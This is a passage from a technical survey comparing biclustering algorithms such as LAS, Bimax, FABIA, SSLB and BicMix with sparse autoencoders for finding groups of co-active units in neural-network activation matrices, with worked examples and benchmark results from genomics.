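Suppose the search starts with units C and D, chosen at random. The five inputs have sums of 6, 1, 5, 0 and 6 over these two units, so the search picks inputs 1 and 5, and the block's average is 3. Over inputs 1 and 5, units A to E have sums of 5, 0, 4, 8 and 1, so the search replaces C with A, and the average rises to 3.25. Over units A and D, the inputs have sums of 9, 1, 9, 1 and 4, so input 3 replaces input 5, and the average rises to 4.5. Choosing the units again changes nothing, so the search stops at inputs 1 and 3 with units A and D.

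If the search starts from columns B and E instead, it picks inputs 2 and 4, and the best columns for those inputs are again B and E. The search stops there, at an average of 3.5, because changing only the rows or only the columns can't improve the block. Because a search can get stuck this way, the algorithm repeats it from 1,000 random starts and keeps the best result. Shabalin and colleagues tested the algorithm on 440 synthetic matrices with planted blocks, and it fell short in three of them until they raised the number of starts to 10,000.

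The algorithm then subtracts the block's average from each of its cells, which leaves 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 0.5 in the example, and searches again. The next search would return the block of inputs 2 and 4. Subtraction keeps the remaining variation, so a cell can belong to two biclusters. In the full algorithm, k and l start at random values and later change to maximise a significance score that weighs the block's average against the number of possible blocks of the same size. Running the algorithm again with the signs reversed finds blocks with low averages.

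*Finding a Large Submatrix of a Gaussian Random Matrix* (Gamarnik and Li, 2016) analyzes how far from the best block such a search tends to stop when the matrix is pure noise. The matrix is n by n with independent standard normal values, and the blocks have a fixed size of k by k. For large n, a single run stops after a small number of steps, at a block with an average of about √(2 log n / k). The best block has an average of about 2√(log n / k), which is √2 times as high. With n = 10,000 and k = 4, these formulas give 2.1 and 3.0.

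A simpler procedure, which starts with one cell and alternately adds the best row and the best column, does better than LAS, reaching about 4/3 of its average for larger k. Gamarnik and Li conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm gets beyond about 1.36 times the LAS average when k grows with n. Missing the best block in pure noise does no harm in itself, but anyone comparing a real bicluster with one found in noise should search both matrices in the same way, because the theoretical maximum may be well above what the algorithm can find.

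Choosing where to start the search is harder in a wide matrix. If a bicluster has 10 of a layer's 14,336 units, then 99% of random sets of ten columns contain none of them. A random half of the columns would contain about five, but also about 7,000 others that would obscure the pattern. Starting from the strongest units on one randomly chosen input is probably better, since those units fire together at least once.

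The computation is manageable at a million rows because each half-step amounts to multiplying the matrix by a list of zeros and ones, which a graphics processor can do for many starts at once.

### Exact enumeration in binary matrices

On a binarised matrix, exact methods can list every block of ones that is inclusion-maximal, meaning that adding any row or column would bring in a zero. Bimax does this by divide and conquer. It picks a row and splits the columns into those where the row has a 1 and those where it has a 0. Rows whose ones all fall in the first set of columns have only zeros in the second set, so Bimax can drop that block of zeros. It then repeats the procedure on two overlapping parts of the matrix that together cover everything else.

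The difficulty is that there can be as many as 2^min(n,m) − 1 maximal blocks, as Prelić et al., who developed Bimax, prove. They also describe an alternative that adds one row at a time and takes time proportional to n × m² × β, where m is the smaller dimension and β is the number of maximal blocks. For a million inputs and 14,336 units, n × m² alone is about 2 × 10¹⁴.

A little noise can produce a huge number of blocks. Suppose 20 units all fire on 20 inputs, except that each unit fails to fire on a different one, leaving 5% of the cells zero. The single bicluster then becomes 1,048,574 maximal blocks, because every nonempty proper subset of the units forms a block with the inputs on which all of them fire. Serin and Vingron report that, as noise increases, Bimax returns far more biclusters than the synthetic data contain.

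Requiring a pattern to hold on a minimum number of inputs shortens the search. Data miners have long used this idea to analyse shopping baskets, where a frequent itemset is a set of products that at least a given number of customers buy together. For a network, each input is a basket and the active units are its contents. If the minimum is 1,000 inputs and units A and D fire together on only 900, the search can skip every set containing both, because no such set can fire together on more than 900.

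Serin and Vingron's algorithm, DeBi, uses such sets as starting points. It begins with the highest counts and works down, removing each set from the search after finding it. It then adds or drops genes using Fisher's exact test, which checks whether a gene's ones are concentrated in the bicluster's samples more than chance would explain. This second step tolerates some noise, but it needs changing for networks because, with a million inputs, even a trivial concentration would pass the test. It would be better to require that a neuron be active on a minimum share of the bicluster's inputs.

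On a desktop computer with 2 gigabytes of memory, the method processed 40,223 gene transcripts in 2,158 tumour samples in 12 minutes, and 22,283 genes in 6,100 samples in 3 hours 45 minutes. It allows biclusters to overlap, but Serin and Vingron found that heavy overlap lowered its accuracy because it treated the shared part as a separate bicluster.

Binary matrices also take little memory. At one bit per cell, a matrix of a million inputs by 14,336 units takes up 1.8 gigabytes. The BiBit algorithm starts from pairs of rows and finds the columns where both have ones. For a network, the rows should be units, because there are about 103 million pairs of units but 500 billion pairs of inputs. With any algorithm, the result depends largely on the binarisation threshold and the minimum bicluster size. In a sample of a million inputs, a minimum of 1,000 rules out every context rarer than one in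 a thousand, and a much lower minimum may bring back the combinatorial explosion.

### Spectral co-clustering

Spectral methods divide the entire matrix at once instead of finding one block at a time. *Co-clustering Documents and Words Using Bipartite Spectral Graph Partitioning* (Dhillon, 2001) starts from the same kind of graph as above, with documents on one side and words on the other. The aim is to split the graph into two parts of similar weight while cutting as few links as possible. Doing this exactly is NP-complete, so the algorithm solves a relaxed version in which each document and word gets a real number instead of being assigned to one part or the other.

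In practice, one divides each entry by the square root of its row sum times its column sum, then computes the second pair of singular vectors of the result. One vector has a number for each row, and the other has a number for each column. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) has row and column sums of 4, so its scaled rows are (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75). The second singular vectors are both proportional to (1, −1), which groups the first row with the first column and the second row with the second column. Further singular vectors allow more than two groups.

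*Spectral Biclustering of Microarray Data (2003)* adapted the idea to find checkerboard patterns in gene expression data, where each group of genes has a typical expression level in each group of samples.

The main setting is the number of groups. The computation is modest even with millions of rows, because standard methods find the leading singular vectors just by repeatedly multiplying the matrix by vectors. Dhillon's version needs nonnegative entries, so it suits binarised activations or absolute attribution scores better than raw activations.

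But spectral co-clustering doesn't allow biclusters to overlap. Padilha and Campello (2017), in *A systematic comparative evaluation of biclustering techniques*, had to test the checkerboard version on separate synthetic data because that version assigns every row and column to disjoint blocks. A neuron that is always active must still go in one block, and a neuron that responds to both poetry and dice can be grouped with only one of them. A small bicluster also has little effect on the leading singular vectors. Spectral co-clustering may be useful for separating large domains, such as code from prose, before a finer search within each.

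### Graphs that link units

Other methods turn the matrix into a graph. QUBIC, a genomics algorithm, uses a graph of genes alone, which correspond to units in a neural network. It rounds each gene's activity to one of a few levels, weights the link between two genes by the number of samples in which both have the same nonzero level, and looks for heavily linked groups. SAMBA includes samples in the graph too, and limits how many links a gene may have so that it can enumerate the possible blocks. This limit would be awkward for a neural network, where a unit active on 3% of a million inputs has 30,000 links.

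Shilov and colleagues' search for neuron groups in Llama-3.1-8B is the closest large-scale counterpart in a language model. Neurons that often rank among the top five of their layers appear together on many prompts by chance, so the search links two neurons using a z-score for how far their joint appearances exceed the number expected from their separate frequencies. If two neurons each rank in the top five on 1% of ten million prompts, chance alone gives about 1,000 joint appearances, and a z-score of 8 takes about 1,250. If each appears on only 1,000 prompts, chance gives 0.1, and two or three joint appearances could reach or nearly reach a z-score of 8. This is a good reason to require at least five joint appearances, as the search also does.

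The team divided the graph into groups with the Leiden algorithm, a standard method for finding communities in networks. Here the algorithm tries to maximize a score, which is the sum of the links inside each group minus a fixed amount γ for every pair of members. A larger γ gives smaller and tighter groups. For example, if three neurons have links of strength 300, 300 and 60, then with γ = 128, keeping all three together scores 660 − 384 = 276, while keeping only one strongly linked pair scores 172. With γ = 256, the three together score −108 and the pair scores 44, so the group splits.

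The best single value of γ, 256, gave groups that passed the causal tests on 5.7% of new prompts. Pooling the groups from six values raised this to 10.3%, and adding eight more values brought almost no gain. Pooling also lets groups overlap somewhat, whereas a single run of Leiden puts each neuron in exactly one group. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that a single run therefore places a neuron that serves several groups in just one of them, and may separate neurons that cooperate.

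The method handles many inputs well. With five neurons from each of 30 layers, each prompt contributes 11,175 pairs, so ten million prompts contribute about 1.1 × 10¹¹. After that, the size of the graph depends on the neurons and not on the number of prompts.

However, the graph no longer records which inputs produced a link. Suppose A and B fire together on code, B and C on poetry, and A and C on recipes. All three pairs have strong links, so they look like a group, even though no input makes all three fire. To find the rows, one has to go back to the matrix, as Shilov and colleagues did by testing each group on individual prompts.

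### Run times and duplicates

Shabalin and colleagues ran several of these algorithms on the same breast tumour data, a matrix of 13,666 genes and 117 samples. One of them, ISA, alternates between rows and columns as LAS does, but instead of keeping a fixed number of rows or columns, it keeps every one whose average exceeds a threshold. Another, OPSM, looks for order-preserving blocks.

| Algorithm | Run time | Biclusters | Effective number |
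|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and Church | under 10 minutes | 60 | 60.0 |
| SAMBA | under 10 minutes | 289 | 171.7 |
| ISA | about 30 minutes | 72 | 42.3 |
| OPSM | about 30 minutes | 15 | 9.1 |
| LAS | 85 minutes | 60 | 48.6 |
| Bimax | about 5 days | 1,977 | 42.9 |

The effective number corrects for duplicates. If N biclusters share a cell, the cell counts as 1/N in each of them, so three identical biclusters add up to one. Bimax's 1,977 biclusters contain about as much distinct material as 43 non-overlapping ones. Cheng and Church's score of 60 results from the masking and doesn't mean that the biclusters are better. The measure is also based only on cells, so two biclusters with the same genes and different samples count as fully distinct. This is consistent with Serin and Vingron's complaint that the algorithm finds highly overlapping sets of genes.

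The run times were measured on hardware from the 2000s, and a matrix of a million inputs and 14,336 units has about 9,000 times as many cells. Searching a sample of the rows avoids much of this computation. Once the search has found a set of units, a single pass through the full matrix can find all the inputs that fit. A sample contains too few examples of rare contexts, though. For those, it is probably better to start with a graph of units built from all the inputs, then run an alternating search from each group to find its rows and correct its columns.

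## Biclusters as sparse factors, and how sparse autoencoders differ

The algorithms described so far search for one block at a time, divide the matrix into groups, or link units in a graph. Other methods model the whole matrix as a sum of biclusters plus noise and estimate all the biclusters together. A sparse autoencoder has almost the same formula, so we can compare the two term by term.

### A bicluster as a factor

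The model is

X = Z Lᵀ + E

where X is the activation matrix, E is noise, and Z and L each have one column for each of K factors. The entry z_ik is the strength of factor k on input i, and l_jk is its weight on unit j. Factor k adds z_ik × l_jk to the cell for input i and unit j, which is the multiplicative pattern again. If its strengths are zero outside a set of inputs I, and its weights are zero outside a set of units J, the pattern appears only where I and J cross. Biclustering becomes a matter of finding the nonzero entries in each column of Z and L, as Moran, Ročková and George (2021), in *Spike-and-Slab Lasso Biclustering*, put it.

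An invented matrix has two factors and no noise. The first factor has weights (2, 1, 0, 0) on units A to D, and the second has weights (0, 2, 1, 0).

| | Strength of factor 1 | Strength of factor 2 | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C | Unit D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 2 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Input 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Input 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
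| Input 5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Input 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first bicluster consists of inputs 1 to 3 with units A and B, and the second consists of inputs 3 to 5 with units B and C. They share one cell, input 3 on unit B, where their contributions of 2 and 4 add up to 6.

Many other pairs of factors fit this matrix equally well. One such pair is the sum and difference of the two factors, suitably scaled. The new weights are proportional to (2, 3, 1, 0) and (2, −1, −1, 0), so each factor now involves three units, and the sum is active on all of inputs 1 to 5. The product Z Lᵀ, and therefore the fit to the data, is unchanged. The singular value decomposition selects one pair by requiring the factors to be at right angles, but the two biclusters here overlap and are not at right angles.

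Biclustering methods instead favour solutions with many zeros by using a prior, a probability distribution that describes which entries of Z and L are plausible before we see the data. Independent normal priors with equal variances would not help, because they make every rotation of the factors equally likely. Moran and colleagues point out that the normal is the only distribution of independent variables with this property, so a prior that favours zeros can make some rotations more likely than others. They do not prove that such a prior always yields a unique solution.

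### FABIA

FABIA stands for "factor analysis for bicluster acquisition". Hochreiter, Bodenhofer and colleagues (2009), in *FABIA*, designed it for gene expression data, which have more extreme values than a normal distribution predicts. The method gives every entry of both Z and L a Laplace prior, with density

p(z) = (1/√2) × exp(−√2 |z|)

This distribution has a sharp peak at zero and heavier tails than the normal, so most entries should be small and a few large. The noise is normally distributed, with a separate variance for each gene.

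FABIA fits the model by expectation maximisation, which alternates between two steps. It first estimates the strengths from the current weights and noise variances, then re-estimates the weights and variances from those strengths. In the second step, it also pushes each weight toward zero by an amount that depends on the gene's noise variance. The Laplace prior makes the first step impossible to compute exactly, so the algorithm replaces it with a normal prior whose variance, ξ, it adjusts for every factor and sample. With a single factor and a noise variance of 1, the estimated strength on an input x is

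z = (l · x) / (l · l + 1/ξ)

With weights (2, 1, 0, 0) and no prior, the inputs (4, 2, 0, 0) and (0.2, 0.1, 0, 0) would have strengths of 2 and 0.1. After repeated updates of ξ, FABIA's estimates are about 1.8 and 0.065. The prior shrinks the weak strength by a larger proportion, but never to exactly zero.

FABIA therefore needs thresholds to decide which inputs and units belong to a bicluster. In the software's manual, *FABIA*, Hochreiter says the right threshold for the weights depends on the problem. By default, the software keeps only the positive or only the negative strengths of each factor, because a gene expression pattern can be absent but not "negatively present". This default is wrong for signed activations. In the code-and-prose example, u and v are equal on code and range from −2 to 2, so the default would drop half of the code inputs.

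The user must also choose the number of biclusters, and the Laplace prior may not be sparse enough for rare features. Kurtosis measures how much of a variable's spread comes from rare, large values, and is 3 for a normal distribution and 6 for a Laplace distribution. Hochreiter and colleagues found values above 30 in data on DNA copy numbers and added sparser priors for such cases. A feature that is active on one input in 1,000, with normally distributed strength, has a kurtosis of 3,000.

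### Spike-and-slab lasso biclustering

A single Laplace distribution has one width, which has to do two jobs. A narrow one removes noise but also shrinks real effects, and a wide one preserves real effects but lets noise through. Spike-and-slab lasso biclustering (SSLB), the method of Moran and colleagues, mixes two Laplace distributions, a narrow "spike" for negligible entries and a wide "slab" for the rest. The prior density of a weight l is

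(1 − θ) × (λ₀/2) exp(−λ₀|l|) + θ × (λ₁/2) exp(−λ₁|l|)

where θ is the expected share of units in the bicluster, and λ₀ is much larger than λ₁. Suppose λ₀ = 50, λ₁ = 1 and θ = 0.1. A weight of 0.02 then has a 99% prior probability of coming from the spike, and the penalty on it has a slope of almost 50. A weight of 1 almost certainly comes from the slab, and the slope is 1. Under FABIA's prior the slope is √2 for both.

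Bai, Ročková and George (2020), in *Spike-and-Slab Meets LASSO*, describe this prior as a continuum. When λ₀ = λ₁, it is the lasso, a standard penalty on the sum of absolute values. As λ₀ grows, it approaches a prior that sets negligible weights to exactly zero. During fitting, SSLB raises λ₀ for the weights from 1 to 10 million in 11 steps, keeping λ₁ at 1 and starting each step from the previous solution. Small weights become exactly zero along the way, so choosing the units in a bicluster requires no separate threshold. An input belongs to the bicluster if its estimated probability of coming from the slab exceeds one half.

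Each bicluster has its own θ, so large and small ones can coexist. SSLB also estimates the number of biclusters by starting with too many factors, 50 by default, and removing those that end up empty. In one version, the prior share of inputs in the kth bicluster is a product of k random numbers between 0 and 1, each with a mean of one half. The expected share is then 50% for the first bicluster, 25% for the second and about one in a million for the twentieth. This prior would be a poor fit for a network with thousands of context-specific features. An optional extension is a more reasonable starting point for such a network because it makes the shares fall much more slowly, in one setting roughly as 1/k².

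Moran and colleagues applied SSLB to the expression of 24,158 genes in 337 breast tumours. It found 30 biclusters, each covering between 0.6% and 31.8% of the patients. One closely matched whether a tumour had oestrogen receptors, although SSLB had not used that information.

*Outcome-guided spike-and-slab Lasso Biclustering* (Vargas-Mieles, Kirk and Wallace, 2025) extends SSLB to use labels such as a patient's disease, so that samples with the same label are more likely to share biclusters. For a network, the labels might be the language of a text or the website it came from. If an analyst uses labels this way, a match between the biclusters and those labels is no longer independent evidence that the biclusters are real.

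### BicMix and broad confounders

Some influences affect nearly every cell in the matrix. In genetics, a whole batch of samples may have been processed differently. In a language model, the influence could be the token's position in the text. If a factor model has only sparse factors, several of them may each fit part of this influence and look like biclusters. Removing the influence beforehand is also risky because, as Gao and colleagues note, the correction often removes real co-variation between genes.

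Their method, BicMix, uses the same factor model but lets each column of Z and each column of L be either sparse or dense. Dense factors can absorb the broad influences while sparse ones describe the biclusters. On the same breast tumour data, Gao and colleagues sorted the factors from 900 runs into four types:

| Genes | Samples | Share of factors | Share of explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
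| Few | Few | 64.1% | 24.7% |
| Few | All | 35.7% | 74.8% |
| All | Few | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| All | All | 0.1% | 0.1% |

A dense factor can be meaningful. Most of the factors with few genes and all samples differed between tumours with and without oestrogen receptors, an important medical distinction. A factor that is positive on code and negative on prose would also be dense over inputs, and it would be a mistake to discard it as a confounder.

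The three methods differ mainly in how much sparsity can vary between biclusters. According to Vargas-Mieles and colleagues, FABIA has the same sparsity for all biclusters, BicMix has two levels, and SSLB has a separate level for each bicluster. BicMix also leaves some values near zero instead of exactly at zero, so Gao and colleagues set a cutoff of 10⁻¹⁰.

### Nonnegative factorisation

A simpler way to encourage sparsity is to require every entry of Z and L to be zero or positive. Contributions then can't cancel, so if one factor puts weight on the wrong unit, no other factor can correct the error. The main attraction of methods that do this is speed. Nicholls and Wallace (2021), in *Comparison of sparse biclustering algorithms for gene expression datasets*, note that these methods were not designed for biclustering, but can produce biclusters after a further step that removes small entries.

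Interpretability researchers have also used nonnegative factorisation on network activations, although *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports that it is no longer one of the main methods for language models. Neurons with negative activations need either the two-column treatment described earlier or a variant of the factorisation that allows negative numbers in one of the two matrices.

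### The sparse autoencoder's objective

Zhong and Huang, in *Biclustering via structured regularized matrix decomposition*, bring many biclustering methods under one formulation, a least-squares fit with penalties on both matrices. With the simplest penalty, the quantity to minimise is

‖X − Z Lᵀ‖² + λ_Z × Σ|z_ik| + λ_L × Σ|l_jk|

An SAE computes the strengths f(x) for an activation vector x, then rebuilds the vector as x̂:

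f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Here W_enc and W_dec are learned matrices, b_enc and b_dec are learned vectors, and σ is a function that sets low values to zero. The training loss, added up over all inputs, is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × Σ|f_k(x)|

If each row of Z contains the values f(x) for one input, and L is the decoder matrix W_dec, the rebuilt matrix is Z Lᵀ plus a constant for each unit. So the SAE is also a sparse factor model, except that L has no penalty and Z must be a fixed function of X.

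Without a penalty on L, an SAE could halve all its strengths and double its decoder weights, which would lower the penalty on strengths without changing x̂. The usual fix, mentioned in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), is to keep every decoder column at a fixed length. Another option is to penalise the number of nonzero strengths instead of their size. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* does this for SAEs trained on Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Its σ leaves values above a learned threshold unchanged and sets lower values to zero. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, 0.6 stays at 0.6 and 0.4 becomes 0.

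### Sparsity over units, and the rotated matrix

An SAE with two latents can reproduce the six-by-four matrix exactly. Its decoder columns are (2, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 1, 0), both of length √5. The encoder can compute f₁ = A/2 and f₂ = C, because only the first factor affects unit A and only the second affects unit C. The first latent is active on inputs 1 to 3 and the second on inputs 3 to 5, which are the rows of the two biclusters.

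We can rotate the space of units to get new units P = (A + B + C + D)/2, Q = (A − B + C − D)/2, R = (A + B − C − D)/2 and S = (A − B − C + D)/2.

| | Unit P | Unit Q | Unit R | Unit S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Input 2 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Input 3 | 6 | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Input 4 | 6 | −2 | 2 | −6 |
| Input 5 | 3 | −1 | 1 | −3 |
| Input 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The factors now have weights (1.5, 0.5, 1.5, 0.5) and (1.5, −0.5, 0.5, −1.5), so each involves all four units, and any combination of the two involves at least three. A biclustering method therefore has no small sets of units to find. SSLB or BicMix might still recover the right inputs, since both allow dense weights, but they would assign every unit to both biclusters.

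The SAE works equally well after the rotation. It only needs to compute f₁ = (P + Q + R + S)/4 and f₂ = (P + Q − R − S)/2, which give the same strengths as before on every input. The reconstruction error and the penalty stay the same because a rotation preserves lengths and the loss doesn't otherwise depend on individual units.

The effect is greater in a wide layer. A direction of length 1 spread evenly over 16 units has a weight of 0.25 on each, and the absolute weights add up to 4. If it is spread evenly over 4,096 units, each weight is about 0.016 and the sum is 64. A penalty on the absolute weights is 16 times as large for the second direction, and a sparse prior may remove it. The SAE's penalty is the same for both directions.

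An SAE latent therefore selects the inputs on which it is active, but it does not select units. In BicMix's terms, it has few samples and all genes, which was one of the two rarest types of factor in the breast tumours. Thresholding the decoder weights after training gives a set of units, but the loss does not push small weights to zero, so the threshold is even more arbitrary than in FABIA.

Latents can still line up with units without being constrained to, as some do in Shabalin and Piotrowski's transcoders, where they nearly copy single neurons. Their results also hint that a few units may be enough to describe a set of inputs, even when the method used to find the set did not look for such a description. For 50 neurons in Gemma 3 4B, they grouped activations into clusters, then asked a language model to tell the clusters apart using only the four other neurons closest to each. Ordinary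 clustering of the full activation vectors did better on this test than clustering based on transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski call this result surprising and say it needs further scrutiny.

### Dictionary size

Biclustering studies usually fit tens or hundreds of factors. Moran and colleagues began with 50 for their breast tumour data and Gao and colleagues with 300, both far fewer than the number of genes. The SAEs for Qwen3-1.7B have about 16,000 or 65,000 latents, 8 or 32 times the 2,048 coordinates of the model's residual stream. With a target of 80 active latents per token, the average latent is active on about 0.5% of tokens in the smaller SAE and about 0.1% in the larger one.

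This difference is one of practice, since BicMix, for instance, can have more factors than genes or samples. But once factors outnumber units, no linear formula can recover all the strengths. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses the smallest case, where a single dimension stores two features as x = a − b, with a and b zero or positive and rarely active together. A nonlinear encoder can estimate a as x when x is positive and b as −x when x is negative. It fails only when both are active. If a = b = 2, for example, x is 0 and the encoder misses both features. As the features become rarer, its error approaches zero, while the best linear formula still misses half of each feature's variance.

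### The learned encoder

A trained SAE processes a new input with one matrix multiplication and the function σ. FABIA and SSLB estimate the strengths for the rows they were fitted on. They can also estimate them for a new row by keeping the weights fixed and repeating the estimation step, but this takes several iterations and a calculation involving all the factors at once.

The speed comes with a restriction on which inputs a latent can be active on. Each latent computes a weighted sum of the units and is active only when the sum exceeds a threshold, so its active inputs are all those on one side of a flat boundary in activation space. In the six-by-four matrix, input 3 lies halfway between inputs 2 and 4, so any weighted sum on input 3 is the average of the sums on the other two, and no latent can be active on input 3 but inactive on both 2 and 4. A factor model doesn't have this restriction,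 because it can give each row any strengths, subject only to the fit and the prior.

A function learned on one set of inputs may also work poorly on another. *From Approximation to Emergence* lists checking the reconstruction on held-out activations as common practice.

### Overlap

Both approaches allow features to overlap and add their contributions where they do. But FABIA favours uncorrelated factors, even if they are somewhat less sparse, because Hochreiter and colleagues wanted to avoid splitting one real bicluster into two factors. The standard SAE loss has no term that discourages correlated features.

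The penalty on strengths can favour a separate entry for an overlap. With decoder columns of length 1, the two latents on input 3 have strengths of about 4.5 each, for a total of 8.9. A third column pointing at input 3 would need a strength of 7.5. A dictionary learner that could choose every strength freely could therefore reduce the penalty by adding this column, but the flat boundary prevents an SAE from using it on input 3 alone. In SSLB, the gain from an extra factor must also outweigh the penalties that the priors place on its weights and on the number of biclusters.

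### Noise

The factor models estimate a noise variance for every unit and divide each squared error by it. An SAE's loss normally weights all squared errors equally, which implicitly assumes the same noise in every unit. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 10 in one unit and 0.1 in another. An error of 1 adds 1 to the SAE's loss for either unit, but in the factor model it counts as 0.01 for the first and 100 for the second. An SAE may therefore use much of its capacity to reconstruct the noise of a few highly variable units, unless the analyst rescales the units first.

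The factor models can also mistake noise for signal when a layer contains many nearly inactive neurons. SSLB's default prior centres the noise variance on the 5th percentile of the columns' variances. If that value is close to zero, the model may initially fit small random variation as signal.

Neither noise model suits a binarised matrix, whose entries are all 0 or 1. *BiSSLB* (Fan and Bai, 2026) adapts SSLB to binary data, with genetic variants and protein interactions as the motivating examples.

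### Scale

The computation SSLB needs grows as nK³ + mK for n inputs, m units and K factors. With a million inputs and 50 factors, the first term is about 10¹¹. With 16,384 factors it would be about 4 × 10¹⁸, assuming the formula still holds when there are more factors than units. Running the work in parallel across inputs shortens the running time but doesn't reduce the total computation. Moran and colleagues report that SSLB took four minutes on a simulated matrix of 300 samples and 1,000 genes.

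The computation an SAE needs per input grows only as mK. Encoding and decoding a million residual-stream vectors from Qwen3-1.7B with 16,384 latents takes about 7 × 10¹³ multiplications, and the SAE can be trained in small batches without holding the matrix in memory. The Qwen3 SAEs were trained in batches of 20,480 tokens on 14 GPUs, with text from a sample of about ten billion tokens. A factor model is more practical for a few hundred preselected units, or for a single domain of text, than for a whole layer.

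### What fitting does not test

Shuffling each column of an activation matrix separately would destroy the relationships between units, but an SAE trained on the result would still return a dictionary. Each latent that was ever active would have its own set of inputs, and the loss would include no comparison that could show these sets were meaningless. A good evaluation score can also imply little. Shi and colleagues cite SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points but which scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

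The priors in the biclustering models offer some protection, because a weak factor may shrink to nothing, but they do not provide a test either. SSLB's membership probabilities assume that its model of the data is correct. FABIA ranks biclusters by how much information they carry about the data, using the sum over inputs of

½ × ln(1 + ξ × Σ l_j²/σ_j²)

where σ_j² is the noise variance of unit j. The score rises with the strength and size of the bicluster, so it can put the candidates in order. It does not give the score that the best bicluster in a matrix without real structure would reach.

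## How well the algorithms recover known biclusters

In real data nobody knows the true biclusters, so researchers plant biclusters in synthetic matrices and measure how much of them an algorithm recovers. All the benchmarks below come from genomics.

### Scoring recovery

Most scores start from the Jaccard index, which is the number of cells two biclusters share divided by the number that either one covers. It can look low even for a decent match. If a planted 10 by 10 block and a found 10 by 10 block share eight rows and eight columns, they have 64 cells in common and together cover 136, so the index is 0.47.

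*TransBic* gives the formulas for two common scores, where G is the set of planted biclusters and D is the set of found ones:

Recovery = the average over g in G of the highest Jaccard index between g and any d in D

Relevance = the average over d in D of the highest Jaccard index between d and any g in G

Low recovery means the algorithm missed planted biclusters, and low relevance means it returned blocks that were not planted. The best setting can differ between the two measures. On 315 synthetic datasets in *HBIC* (2024), one version of the algorithm had the best recovery and another had the best relevance.

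Neither score penalises duplicates. Clustering error does, because it pairs each found bicluster with at most one planted bicluster. It equals d_max/|U|, where d_max is the largest number of shared cells that any such pairing achieves, and |U| is the number of cells covered by either set, counting a cell more than once if several biclusters in the same set cover it. Despite the name, 1 is the best score. Here are the three scores for two planted blocks of 100 cells each, with no overlap:

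| What the algorithm returns | Recovery | Relevance | Clustering error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both blocks | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Three copies of both blocks | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| One of the two blocks | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both blocks and two spurious ones of 100 cells | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Castanho and colleagues list eight properties that Horta and Campello proposed for measures of how well an algorithm recovers known biclusters. Clustering error has seven of them. Padilha and Campello note that the measures used in earlier comparisons had at most one. An earlier study had concluded that most algorithms do worse as the number of biclusters grows, but Padilha and Campello used better measures and found nine algorithms that were barely affected. The earlier study had also tested six of those nine.

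Clustering error counts cells, so it barely penalizes an algorithm for missing a small bicluster, such as one that holds only in a rare context. If an algorithm finds a planted block of 10,000 cells but misses a second block of 100 cells, its clustering error score is 0.99, while its recovery is only 0.5. Reporting all three scores is safer, as *NoiBic* does for a recent gene expression algorithm.

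### Seventeen algorithms on small matrices

Padilha and Campello compared 17 algorithms on 4,080 synthetic and 62 real datasets. Most of the synthetic tests used a matrix of normally distributed noise with 500 rows and 200 columns, in which one or more 50-by-50 blocks were planted.

The first test measured which patterns each of 15 algorithms could recover. Eleven recovered blocks in which every value was 5, far above the background. Only CPB, which looks for rows that correlate strongly with a reference row over some of the columns, recovered the multiplicative pattern, the most natural one for activations. FABIA assumes a multiplicative model but did well only on blocks of high values. Cheng and Church's algorithm is designed for additive blocks but did best on constant blocks of zeros.

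They then made the task harder in five ways, testing each algorithm only on patterns it could recover. A "yes" means good results at every level of difficulty.

| Algorithm | More noise | More biclusters | Equal overlap in rows and columns | Unequal overlap | Different sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiBit, Bimax | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| SAMBA | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| LAS, COALESCE | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
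| CPB | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| FABIA, ISA | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Plaid | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| QUBIC | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Cheng and Church, OPSM, DeBi | no | no | no | no | no |

Plaid models the matrix as a sum of layers. COALESCE grows a bicluster from two highly correlated genes, and when two planted blocks overlapped, it usually returned one large block that covered both. OPSM failed with any noise, because a small change in the values can alter their order.

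No algorithm did well in all five tests, and the tests were fairly easy. A value of 5 is five standard deviations above the background, and still 3.5 standard deviations above it at the highest noise level. No test matrix had more than five biclusters. Padilha and Campello also gave Bimax and BiBit the true number of rows and columns in each planted block, which nobody would know for a neural network. This probably explains why Bimax was among the fastest algorithms on matrices with up to 32,000 rows, although it had taken about five days on the breast tumour data described earlier.

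No algorithm was best overall on the real datasets either. On 35 cancer datasets, spectral biclustering and a similar checkerboard method were best at grouping patients. They had an advantage because they assign every patient to a group, while the scoring counted each patient left out by another algorithm as a separate cluster. On the other 27 datasets, the ranking depended on how the comparison used known gene sets.

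### Larger matrices and more biclusters

Nicholls and Wallace compared eight algorithms on matrices in which they had planted between 5 and 400 biclusters. Their basic matrix had 100 samples, 1,000 genes and 20 biclusters, and the largest had 6,000 samples and 10,000 genes. The biclusters could overlap, with their effects added together. The algorithms came from four classes: adaptive Bayesian methods (SSLB and BicMix), nonnegative factorisation (nsNMF and SNMF), tensor methods that treat tissue as a third dimension (MultiCluster and SDA), and two popular older methods (FABIA and Plaid).

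| Algorithm | Clustering error | Time on smaller matrices | Time on the largest matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSLB | 0.37 | 10 seconds | 1.9 hours |
| BicMix | 0.30 | 52 seconds | 3.1 hours |
| SNMF | 0.24 | 12 seconds | 2.4 minutes |
| FABIA | 0.21 | 5 seconds | 24 minutes |
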